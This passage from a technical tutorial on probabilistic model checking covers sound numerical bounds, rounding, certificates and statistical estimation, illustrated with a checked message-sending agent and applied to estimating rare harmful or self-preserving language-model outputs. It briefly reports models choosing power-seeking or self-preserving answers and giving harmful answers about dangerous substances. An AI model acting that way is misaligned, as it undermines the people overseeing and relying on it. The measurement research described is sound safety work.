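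Interval iteration fixes the fault, but on the model with the answer 0.75, both tools needed about 300,000 iterations to get a correct result. Quatmann and Katoen propose a variant that splits the probability of reaching the target into two parts: reaching it within *k* steps and reaching it later. The variant uses the values it has already computed to bound the later part from both sides, instead of starting its upper values at 1. On their benchmarks, it was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

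### Rounding

Even a correct stopping rule can give a wrong result, because computers normally round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. The lower sequence for the message-sending agent should stay below 1/901, which is 0.0011098.... With rounding it goes 0, 0.00100, 0.00110, 0.00111, and the last of these is above the true value, but the program would still treat it as a lower bound.

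Real tools keep about 15 digits, so their errors are far smaller, but those errors can still make a verdict wrong. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested a model in which a run reaches the target directly with probability 1/2. With probability one in a million, it instead takes a side route, where it reaches the target only if two more one-in-a-million events occur. The total probability of reaching the target is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds to 1/2.

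Hartmanns asked three tools whether the probability was at most 1/2. The right answer is no. PRISM and Storm both answered yes in their default settings. Storm answered yes even with its option for a sound algorithm, and so did mcsta, the Modest Toolset's model checker, when it used interval iteration. PRISM's interval iteration gave the right answer only when the requested precision was 10⁻¹¹ or coarser. PRISM and Storm were both right when they calculated with exact fractions.

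Wimmer and colleagues, who built the original version of this model in 2008, wrote that once people have agreed on the numbers in a model, uncertainty about those numbers is no excuse for calculating badly. They were rejecting the argument that a tiny error, such as 10⁻¹⁸ here, doesn't matter when the model's probabilities are themselves estimates. Errors in those estimates can have a much larger effect than rounding. If the agent's rate of bad drafts were 11% instead of 10%, its failure probability would rise by about 11%.

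In another of their examples, a tiny rounding error changed the answer from 0 to 1. A property can contain a threshold test inside a larger question. Here the tools had to compute, in effect, the probability that a run starts in a state from which the chance of success is at most 1/2. The chance is slightly more than 1/2, so the correct answer was 0. PRISM and another tool, MRMC, rounded the chance to exactly 1/2, so the starting state passed the test and they returned 1. Such errors occur only when the threshold is almost exactly at the true value, which is rare if a person picks a round number such as 0.002 for an agent with a failure probability near 0.001. But small numbers arise easily in models with many retries. The probability that the message-sending agent has 18 drafts rejected in a row is already about 10⁻¹⁸.

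Hartmanns fixes this by controlling the direction of rounding, which modern processors allow. The program rounds the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up. With three digits, the lower values for the agent then rise from 0.00100 to 0.00109 to 0.00110 and stay there, and the upper values fall to 0.00112 and stay there. The final interval, from 0.00110 to 0.00112, cannot shrink further with so few digits, but it always contains the true value, which here is 1/901.

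An interval also shows whether a threshold question can be settled yet. After three drafts, the interval for the agent runs from 0.00110 to 0.00208, so we cannot yet tell whether the probability is at most 0.002. One more round lowers the upper end to 0.00121, which shows that it is. A program should return "unknown" as long as the threshold lies inside the interval. Hartmanns found that none of the three tools appeared to make this check.

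### Certificates: checking the answer instead of the program

A program that uses a sound method and rounds in the right direction may still have bugs. To help catch errors, it can also output a certificate, which is data that lets a simpler program check the result independently. Wimmer and colleagues called for certificates in 2008. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed certificates that work for every finite Markov decision process.

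For an upper bound, the certificate is simply a list x that gives a claimed bound for each state. Let B(x) be the list that results from putting these numbers into the right-hand sides of the equations once. If no number in B(x) is larger than the corresponding number in x, written B(x) ≤ x, then every number in x is a true upper bound. Here is the check for the claim that the message-sending agent fails with probability at most 0.0012:

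| State | Claimed bound, x | B(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 0.0012 | 0.1 × 0.0112 = 0.00112 |
| Good draft at the checker | 0 | 0 |
| Bad draft at the checker | 0.0112 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 = 0.011188 |
| Good message sent | 0 | 0 |
| Bad message sent | 1 | 1 |

No entry in the last column exceeds its neighbour, so the claim is proved.

This works because the values in value iteration from below never exceed x. The iteration starts with 0 everywhere except at the target, and these starting values are at most x. The equations only add numbers and multiply them by probabilities, so larger inputs never produce smaller outputs. After one step, the values are therefore at most B(x), which is at most x. The same argument applies to every later step. The iteration approaches the true probabilities, so they cannot exceed x either.

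The argument has the same structure as a proof by invariant, with numbers in place of yes-or-no statements. One checks a single step from every state, and the conclusion covers runs of any length. A false bound always fails this check. For example, if the claimed bound for *drafting* were 0.0011, slightly below 1/901, no choice of numbers for the other states would satisfy the inequality. With two checkers to choose from, B takes the larger of the two results, and the bounds 0.0056 for *drafting* and 0.0556 for a bad draft pass the check.

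Hartmanns and Kaminski had used this inequality to repair value iteration. Their method runs value iteration until it seems to have converged, raises the results slightly to guess an upper bound, and applies the equations again. If every value falls, the guess is correct. If not, the program continues from below and tries again later.

Proving a lower bound takes more than reversing the inequality to x ≤ B(x). Giving every state the value 1 satisfies the reversed inequality, but 1 is not a lower bound on the agent's failure probability. The inequality can't rule out the value 1 for *good message sent*, because that state leads only to itself. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a second list that gives each state a rank, a number that limits its distance from the target. For the agent, *bad message sent* has rank 0, *bad draft at the checker* rank 1 and *drafting* rank 2. Every state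 with a claimed probability above zero must have a finite rank. *Good message sent* can't have one because it never reaches the target, so the false certificate fails. The values 0.0011 for *drafting* and 0.01108 for a bad draft pass, which proves that the agent's failure probability is between 0.0011 and 0.0012.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, that valid certificates always give correct bounds, and they generated a checking program from that proof. The program calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. They also changed Storm to produce certificates and tested it on 447 problems, most of them from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, the field's standard collection. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory, and the upper and lower bounds had to agree to within a relative difference of 10⁻⁶.

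Exact policy iteration, a modified form of interval iteration, or both produced a valid certificate for 396 of the 447. These are the collection's first formally certified reference results. The published results for the other 51 may still be correct, because a run may have exceeded its time or memory limit.

Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates in these tests because even its tiny rounding errors were enough to break the inequality in some state. The modified version rounds in the safe direction and moves each value only part of the way in each step. Producing a certificate usually took no more than twice as long as solving the problem without one when using exact policy iteration, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long when using the modified interval iteration.

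The 396 certificates are those that passed an exact check inside Storm. Adding the separate, formally verified checker roughly doubled the running time of policy iteration with certificates, and some problems then exceeded the limits. Reading the files took much of that time. Failed checks also exposed bugs in the new Storm code while the team was writing it.

Since then, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) has extended certificates to several requirements at once. For example, a server might have to answer every request with probability above 0.9 while keeping its probability of failure below 0.01. Such combinations matter for agents too, because an agent that never sends anything would satisfy a limit on bad messages alone.

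### Proving the program itself correct

The other route is to prove that the program always computes correct bounds, so that no individual result needs a certificate. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) does this for interval iteration. Its proof in Isabelle/HOL starts with the mathematics of Markov decision processes and extends to low-level code, including the rounding of every operation.

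They had good reasons not to rely on handwritten proofs. They report that the published description of Quatmann and Katoen's method contains a small omission that shows up on only one of the 78 models in the standard collection. They also found that mcsta's interval iteration for expected costs never converges for some inputs.

On 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states, the verified program was about as fast as mcsta's existing code, although verified programs are often much slower than ordinary ones. It used on average 20% more memory than the version with standard rounding. The theorem guarantees that the two results enclose the true probability, but not that they end up close together, because rounding might stop them from converging. In the tests they always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other.

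The proof covers only the central algorithm. mcsta still uses unverified code to read the model, convert its probabilities into floating-point numbers and merge end components. The certificate checker also relies on unverified code to build the model from its description and read in the files, so a bug in that code could lead to a valid proof about the wrong model.

With certificates, developers can keep improving a fast, unverified program without changing the proof. The verified program doesn't need to store or read certificates, but anyone who speeds up its algorithm has to prove the new version correct. Either way, the user gets a theorem about the five-row table instead of a number from a program that is usually right. "The probability of a bad message is at most 0.0012" is then proved to the same standard as "the agent sends nothing unchecked".

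### How large a model can be

All these methods need a value for every state, and the number of states can grow quickly. The state of a system with several parts has to record the state of each part, so the numbers of states in the parts multiply. This is called the state explosion problem. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) uses the example of *N* professors, each of whom is away, filling in a scheduling poll or done. Together they have 3 to the power *N* states, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 professors. Ten copies of the message-sending agent have nearly 10 million states, and 20 copies have about 95 trillion.

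If the copies never affect one another, one can analyse a single copy and multiply the probabilities. The explosion in the number of states is unavoidable only when the parts interact, for instance when the agents share a checker that gets overloaded. Adding detail also causes an explosion. The agent has five states only because its table reduces each draft to "good" or "bad". If a state recorded the text of a 100-word draft, with 10,000 possible words in each position, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ possible drafts.

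Tools save space in two main ways. One is to merge states that behave the same with respect to the property. In the agent's table, *good draft at the checker* and *good message sent* can be merged because neither leads to a bad message. For ten identical agents, a tool only has to track how many are in each state, which cuts nearly 10 million combinations to 1,001. Volk and colleagues removed 95% of the states in the fruit-picking game this way. The saving disappears if every agent has slightly different probabilities.

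The other way is to store the model as a decision diagram, a compact graph that exploits repeated patterns. Storm stored the game's 22,469 states in a diagram with 88 nodes. Irregular models compress much less, and the compression can introduce its own rounding. Wimmer and colleagues found that the library behind PRISM's diagrams treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻¹². Memory is often the limiting factor. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) reports that the performance of current tools drops sharply once a model no longer fits in memory.

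The experiments of 2025 give a rough idea of the sizes that are feasible when a program stores every state separately.

| Method | Number of states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions or modified interval iteration, with certificates (Chatterjee and colleagues) | Up to 100,000 | Usually finished within a minute |
| The same | More than 10 million | Usually ran out of time |
| Verified interval iteration with safe rounding (Kohlen and colleagues) | 1 million to 100 million | Solved all 49 problems, each within 10 minutes |
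| Unverified interval iteration with standard rounding (Kohlen and colleagues) | 1 million to 100 million | The same, with somewhat less memory |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Kohlen and colleagues had a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, eight times what Chatterjee and colleagues allowed, and they timed only the iteration, not the construction of the model. The difference between exact and approximate arithmetic is still real, because exact fractions tend to grow longer with every operation, while a floating-point number always takes 64 bits.

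Sound bounds take little extra memory. Interval iteration stores two values per state, while plain value iteration stores one. For 100 million states, the second set of values takes 0.8 gigabytes, usually less than the model's transition table.

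## Estimating a probability from simulated runs

If the model of the message-sending agent includes the full text of each draft, it has far too many states for any method that needs a value for every state. It is still easy to simulate, because a simulator only has to track the current state and draw the next one at random.

### From runs to an interval

Statistical model checking has four steps:

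1. Simulate a run. Start in *drafting*, draw each next state with the probabilities in the table, and continue until the agent stops.
2. Score it. A run that ends in a bad message scores 1, and any other run scores 0.
3. Repeat this *n* times, independently, and add up the scores.
4. Calculate an interval from the total.

The second step requires runs to end. In some models a run can enter a group of states that it never leaves, and a simulator that stores only the current state cannot detect this. Budde and colleagues therefore assume that every such group is a single state that leads only to itself, which is true of most models that people verify.

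Suppose 10,000 runs of the agent produce 11 bad messages. The estimate is 0.0011, and the fourth step has to add a margin. The simplest sound method uses a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the estimate is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to an estimate that is too low. To keep the total chance of error below δ, one needs

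n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, this gives 18,445 runs. With 10,000 runs the margin is 0.0136, so the interval for the agent goes from 0 to 0.0147.

Okamoto's interval is wide for 10,000 runs because its margin doesn't depend on the number of bad messages, so it has to be wide enough for a true probability of ½, where the results vary most. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses that number. Its upper end is the failure probability at which 10,000 runs would have a 2.5% chance of producing 11 or fewer bad messages, and its lower end is the probability at which they would have a 2.5% chance of producing 11 or more. For the agent, this gives 0.00055 to 0.00197, which is about a tenth as wide as Okamoto's interval and still sound.

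Clopper-Pearson also needs fewer runs than Okamoto's bound when the user fixes the margin in advance. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, it needs at most 9,701 runs, about half of Okamoto's number. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise against Okamoto's bound.

### Intervals that miss too often

A method's coverage is the share of repetitions in which its interval contains the true value. A sound method's coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, but many popular methods reach that level only on average over all possible true values.

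The interval in most textbooks, named after Abraham Wald, assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. Its margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the estimate and n is the number of runs. In 1,000 simulated runs of the agent, there is a 33% chance of seeing no bad message. The formula then gives a margin of zero, so the interval is the single number 0, which isn't the true probability. Across repeated sets of 1,000 runs, the interval contains the true probability about 67% of the time.

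Budde and colleagues checked whether every current tool they knew of used a sound method by default. Eight tools let the user choose the number of runs, and five of those used a sound method. Ten let the user choose the precision, and only two of those were sound. Both used Okamoto's bound, so no tool was both sound and efficient for a chosen precision. PRISM was unsound in both cases. The researchers have since changed their own simulator, modes, to use Clopper-Pearson.

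The problem can be worse for averages than for probabilities. Verification tools also estimate expected rewards, meaning the average of some number that each run produces, such as a cost or a waiting time. One example in the same study amounts to a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing, so the average payout is 1. In 500 runs there is a 61% chance that nobody wins. All the payouts are then 0, and the usual formula again returns an interval of zero width. The measured coverage of a nominal 95% interval was about 39%.

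That example was designed to be difficult, so they also tried 44 benchmark problems with 1,000 runs each, repeating every analysis 5,000 times. The usual interval's coverage was significantly too low on 10 of the 44. Its coverage averaged close to 95% and was never below 91%, so it does fall short on some realistic models, but usually not by much.

To estimate an average reward, a sound method needs a known upper limit on the reward a run can earn. Without one, a rare reward that no sampled run has earned could be large enough to dominate the average. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which puts a confidence band around the entire distribution of rewards. A follow-up, *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), uses the same band to bound quantiles, such as the number of drafts that 99% of runs stay within. One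 set of runs supports all these bounds at once, with no loss of confidence.

### Stopping early

To avoid unnecessary runs, many tools recalculate the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This invalidates the guarantee, because the same data determine both where the interval lies and how wide it is. When the runs happen to include too few failures, the estimate is too low and the interval is narrow, so the procedure tends to stop just when the data are misleading.

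In an extreme case, a tester checks Wald's interval for the agent from the hundredth run onwards and stops once the margin is at most 0.001. There is an 89% chance that the first 100 runs are all clean. The margin is then zero, so the tester stops at once with an interval that misses the true probability. If the tester had decided on 10,000 runs beforehand, the same formula would have given an interval that covers the true probability about 92% of the time.

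Like Wald's formula, the Clopper-Pearson method can fall below the stated confidence when a tool uses it to decide when to stop sampling, although it is sound for a fixed number of runs. On the 44 benchmark problems, the standard rule for stopping early had significantly too little coverage in 16 cases. In the worst case, a nominal 95% interval contained the true probability only 72% of the time.

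There are sound ways to use fewer runs. One is to use part of δ on a small first sample, which gives a rough range for the probability, and then calculate how many more runs the worst value in that range requires. If the question is only whether the probability lies above or below a threshold, another option is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which allows the data to be checked after every run. Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain this test in detail in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*.

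Suppose we ask whether the agent's failure probability is at most 0.002. No test can reliably tell 0.00199 from 0.00201 in a reasonable time, so the user names a range around the threshold, here 0.0015 to 0.0025, in which either answer is acceptable. This range is called the indifference region. After each run, we calculate how many times more likely the results so far would be if the probability were 0.0025 than if it were 0.0015. A run with a bad message multiplies this ratio by 0.0025/0.0015, or 5/3, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.9975/0.9985, just below 1.

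If the user accepts a 5% chance of error either way, the test stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and answers "above", or when it falls to 1/19 and answers "at most". With no bad messages, it stops after 2,939 runs. Each bad message postpones that by about 510 runs. For the agent's true rate of 1/901 the test takes about 6,800 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs roughly 21,000. (The stopping values are approximations, so the true chance of error can slightly exceed 5%, but it is never above 5.3%.)

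At the edges of the indifference region, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average. Inside the region, the error rates are not guaranteed, and an agent with a failure probability of 0.0021 would wrongly get the verdict "at most 0.002" about 31% of the time.

Every test has a weakness when the true probability is near the threshold. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014), in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, classify tests by this weakness. Some, like Wald's, may give a wrong answer more often than their error limit allows. Others may give no answer. The rest stay within their error limit and always reach an answer, but may need an extremely large number of runs.

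### When the runs contain no failures

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how high the failure probability could still be. If it is *p*, then *n* independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of *p* for which this is below δ would make the clean record a surprise, so we reject them. The largest value that remains is

p = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

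Showing that the agent's failure probability is at most 0.002 therefore takes 1,497 clean runs. The claim is true, since the actual probability is 1/901, little more than half of 0.002. But the agent has only a 19% chance of completing that many runs without a failure, so a tester who insists on a clean record will usually fail to establish the claim. A tester can instead decide in advance to do more runs and allow some failures. The table shows three such plans, each of which would establish the bound of 0.002 at 95% confidence.

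| Number of runs | Bad messages allowed | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,497 | 0 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 12 | 68% |
| 20,000 | 29 | 93% |

An agent whose failure probability is really above 0.002 has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of them.

The number of clean runs needed is proportional to 1/p, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. But it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing the chance of error δ from 5% to one in a billion multiplies the runs by ln(10⁹)/ln(20), which is about 7. For the bound of 0.002, this raises the number of clean runs from 1,497 to about 10,350.

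Products with many users need evidence from a large number of runs, because even rare behaviours can occur often. According to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily. Showing with 95% confidence that a behaviour's probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs in which it never occurs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, also loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

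Measuring a small probability takes even more runs than bounding it. Estimating the agent's failure rate to within 10% of its value takes about 346,000 runs, and estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ that precisely takes about 380 billion.

### Simulating an agent that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces these numbers by simulating an altered agent that fails more often, then correcting the estimate for the change. If the altered checker misses half of all bad drafts instead of 1%, about one run in 19 ends badly instead of one in 901.

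A bad run now counts as its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one, instead of as 1. Good runs still count as 0. If the first draft is bad and gets through, the run has probability 0.001 in the original model and 0.05 in the altered one, so it counts as 0.02. If one bad draft is rejected before a second gets through, the run counts as 0.0396. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of 1/901, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. It also varies much less than the ordinary estimate, so getting within 10% takes about 7,400 runs instead of 346,000.

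The method works only if one can calculate the probability of each sampled run in both models, and if every failing run that is possible in the original is also possible in the altered version. Suppose the altered agent also gave up after its first rejection. The estimate would settle at 0.001, about 10% too low, because failing runs with a rejected draft would never appear in the sample. More runs would not correct the error, and one could not detect it from the data. In practice the same thing happens if the altered model makes some kind of failure possible but extremely unlikely.

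Language models meet the first demand if you have access to their probabilities. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to estimate how often a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. The samples came from an altered copy of the model that gives such answers more readily, with some of the original model's probabilities mixed in so that no answer became impossible.

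The researchers first drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74% of them received at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples. The importance-sampling estimates agreed with these direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, however, 10,000 direct samples contain only about one harmful answer, so the reference counts are also rough.

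### Approaching the failure in stages

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and breaks the rare event into more likely steps. To send a bad message, the agent must first submit a bad draft to the checker. Its first draft is bad with probability 0.1, and from that state it fails with probability 10/901. Multiplying the two gives a failure probability of 1/901. A tester can estimate the first probability from ordinary runs, save the runs that reach the checker with a bad draft, and start many copies from there to estimate the second.

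This saves little for a five-state agent. But if an event has probability 10⁻⁹ and can be divided into nine stages that each succeed a tenth of the time, a few thousand runs per stage may be enough instead of billions. The tester must be able to save a run and resume it from the same point, and needs a measure of progress towards the failure.

Progress toward the rare event is hard to measure in language models. Liu and colleagues pause a model at intervals while it writes, group the unfinished texts, and make extra copies of those that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Each copy gets a share of the original's weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased however the texts are grouped. They tested this on a small story-writing model, using an opening for which about one story in 80,000 is toxic.

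The best grouping, which used the model's internal activity early in the story and a toxicity score later on, was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling. Random grouping was about a fifth as efficient, and roughly nine in ten of its estimates were zero. Those estimates are also unbiased, because occasional large ones make up for the zeros, but being unbiased doesn't make a single estimate reliable.

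Splitting has an advantage if the definition of failure changes after the samples are drawn. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and re-estimated the probability from the samples they already had. Two methods that had learned to sample the original event gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the newly included stories. Estimates from the best versions of splitting were off by no more than about 2%.

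Other researchers look for rare inputs instead of rare answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies very small models and inputs that trigger one specific next token with a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over the inputs often found no trigger and estimated their probability as zero. The paper's method, which applies splitting to the model's internal activity, avoids many of these zeros. However, it samples from an approximation of that activity, so its estimate is biased where the approximation is wrong.

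Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to models they can only query from outside, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate prompts from a precisely defined random distribution and move in stages towards prompts that cause excessively long answers, sometimes using only 200 queries. The resulting probability applies to that distribution, and they describe it as a controlled measure for comparing models, not an estimate of how often users would see the behaviour.

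### Forecasting failures beyond the test

The bounds above use only whether each run passed or failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a test by measuring how likely each query is to produce the behaviour in question, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query may get a harmless answer in a test and still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

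The paper estimates the largest elicitation probability among many more queries than the test contained by ranking the test queries and extrapolating from the top of the list. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4, a factor of ⅔. If it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, one query in 10,000 will reach about 0.002, and one in 100,000 about 0.017.

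The method fits a straight line to the ten highest values of −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is a query's elicitation probability. It plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each value against that value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight. The researchers assumed that this shape applies to language models and checked the assumption against data.

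One study generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability that Claude models would produce a particular harmful answer to each query. It then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

- When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.
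- Over all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.
- The method gave too low a figure 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time.

In a second experiment, the queries were system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. The behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

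These forecasts are useful, but they are weaker evidence than a bound. After 900 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is at most 0.0033, which would allow about 300 failures in 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues can say more because they assume that the trend continues, but they give no margin of error or confidence level. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so the method doesn't account for attackers who adapt. Their forecasts cover at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has the data to check that.

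### Choices that no simulator can make

All these methods need a probability for every step, so a simulator has to settle the open choice between the two checkers. If it tosses a fair coin for each draft, it will return an interval around 1/301, or 0.0033. More runs will narrow that interval but won't move it towards the worst case, which is 1/181, or 0.0055.

Researchers use methods like the coin toss in practice. When Budde and colleagues needed Markov chains for their experiments, they turned decision processes into chains by choosing uniformly at random. The PRISM language treats open choices the same way in a model declared as a Markov chain. The procedure is sound for the resulting chain, but it does not estimate the probability under the worst strategy. Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore require that a model used in statistical model checking either have no open choices or come with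 a stated rule for making them.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues describe how modes handles models with open choices in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*. By default it rejects them. It can also draw many strategies at random, simulate each one and keep the worst result. This can show that the worst-case probability is at least a certain value, but it can't rule out a higher one. If a model has 20 states with two options each and only one combination is very dangerous, a random strategy has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. The calculation with a maximum in each equation covers all the combinations without trying them one by one.

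### What each method costs

When a model has no open choices and fits in memory, the numerical and statistical methods both work, and the choice depends on which is faster. Younes and colleagues compared them in 2006 on models of queues and of a server that visits several stations in turn, checking each time whether a probability was above or below ½. The numerical method needed memory in proportion to the number of states, and with a limit of 700 megabytes it could handle about 27 million states. The statistical method stored only the current state and never ran out of memory. Its running time depended on the number and length of the runs, not directly on the number of states.

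One model in the 2025 follow-up by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues has 17 billion states. Interval iteration would need about 270 gigabytes of memory just to store its two values per state. A simulator needs far less memory and gets a usable interval for a quantile from 100 runs.

Greater accuracy takes the numerical method almost no extra time, but it can slow the statistical method greatly. In Younes and colleagues' experiments, cutting the chance of error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ roughly doubled the sampling time, while making the indifference region a hundred times narrower increased it about a hundredfold. On a model with about ten thousand states, sampling was faster than the numerical method until the region extended only about 0.00007 to either side of the threshold.

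The same pattern appeared in QComp 2020, a competition for these tools. The organisers gave each tool up to 30 minutes per problem. In one track, an answer had to be within 5% of the true value with probability 0.95. In another, it had to be within 0.1%, but tools could use methods that don't guarantee this accuracy, such as ordinary value iteration. The table shows how many of the Markov chain problems each tool solved.

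| Tool | Method | Solved, 5% error allowed | Solved, 0.1% error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| modes | Simulation | 27 | 19 |
| Storm | Numerical | 32 | 33 |
| PRISM | Numerical | 22 | 24 |
| mcsta | Numerical | 17 | 15 |

With a 5% error allowed, modes was much faster than the numerical tools on most problems and finished more than 20 of them within a few seconds. It slowed down when the event was fairly rare. With a 0.1% error allowed, it was no longer competitive, because the number of runs grows with the square of the precision, so an error limit 50 times smaller takes about 2,500 times as many. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the next competition shifted its focus to newer kinds of problem.

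## Bounding what a language model will output

The methods in the last section run a language model many times and count what it produces. Anyone who can read the model's next-token probabilities can instead bound the probability of a bad response without estimating anything.

### Prefixes as states

Text generation is a Markov chain if each state is a prefix, meaning all the text the model has written so far. Because the prompt stays fixed, the next step depends only on the current prefix. Each step adds one token, and a special end marker finishes the response.

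For the message-sending agent, the 0.1 probability of a bad draft was an assumption. Here the probabilities come from the model itself, so nobody has to assume them or estimate them from logs. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* that the chain also has no loops, since a prefix only grows, so reachability probabilities can be calculated in a single pass from the finished responses back to the start.

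In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) compute the probability of one particular response from a single forward pass (one evaluation of the network). They prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and restricted sampling to the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The model continues with the novel's exact words with probability 0.1431, about one time in seven.

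A model with a 150,000-token vocabulary has about 10¹⁶⁵ possible 32-token responses, so nobody can add up the bad ones one by one.

The probabilities are also exact only for one way of running the model. Rounding errors depend on the order of operations, which on a graphics processor can change with its other work. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models repeatedly on the same prompts while varying the other prompts processed alongside them. Next-token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less.

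### Settled and unsettled probability

*BEAVER*, by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (December 2025, since revised), describes a program of the same name. The program takes a language model, a prompt and an oracle, which is another program that decides whether a finished response is acceptable. BEAVER grows a tree of prefixes from the empty response. At each step it picks the most probable prefix it hasn't yet processed and runs one forward pass of the model to get the probability of every one-token extension.

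Suppose the message-sending agent has to answer a yes-or-no question, and its language model can output only three tokens: "yes", "no" and the end marker. A draft is bad if it contradicts itself by containing both words, and good otherwise, even if it is empty. The first token is "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with probability 0.3 and the end marker with probability 0.1. After each word, the model ends the draft with probability 0.8, repeats the word with probability 0.1 and switches to the other word with probability 0.1.

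| Prefix expanded | Its probability | Settled as good | Settled as bad | Unsettled | Bounds on the probability of a good draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1 |
| yes | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 to 0.94 |
| no | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| yes yes | 0.06 | 0.868 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.868 to 0.904 |
| no no | 0.03 | 0.892 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.892 to 0.901 |

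Expanding "yes", for example, splits its probability of 0.6 into three parts. The finished draft "yes" gets 0.48 and is good. "Yes no" gets 0.06 and is bad however it continues. "Yes yes" gets the remaining 0.06 and is still unsettled. The lower bound is the probability settled as good, which assumes that everything unsettled will turn out bad. The upper bound is 1 minus the probability settled as bad, which assumes that everything unsettled will turn out good.

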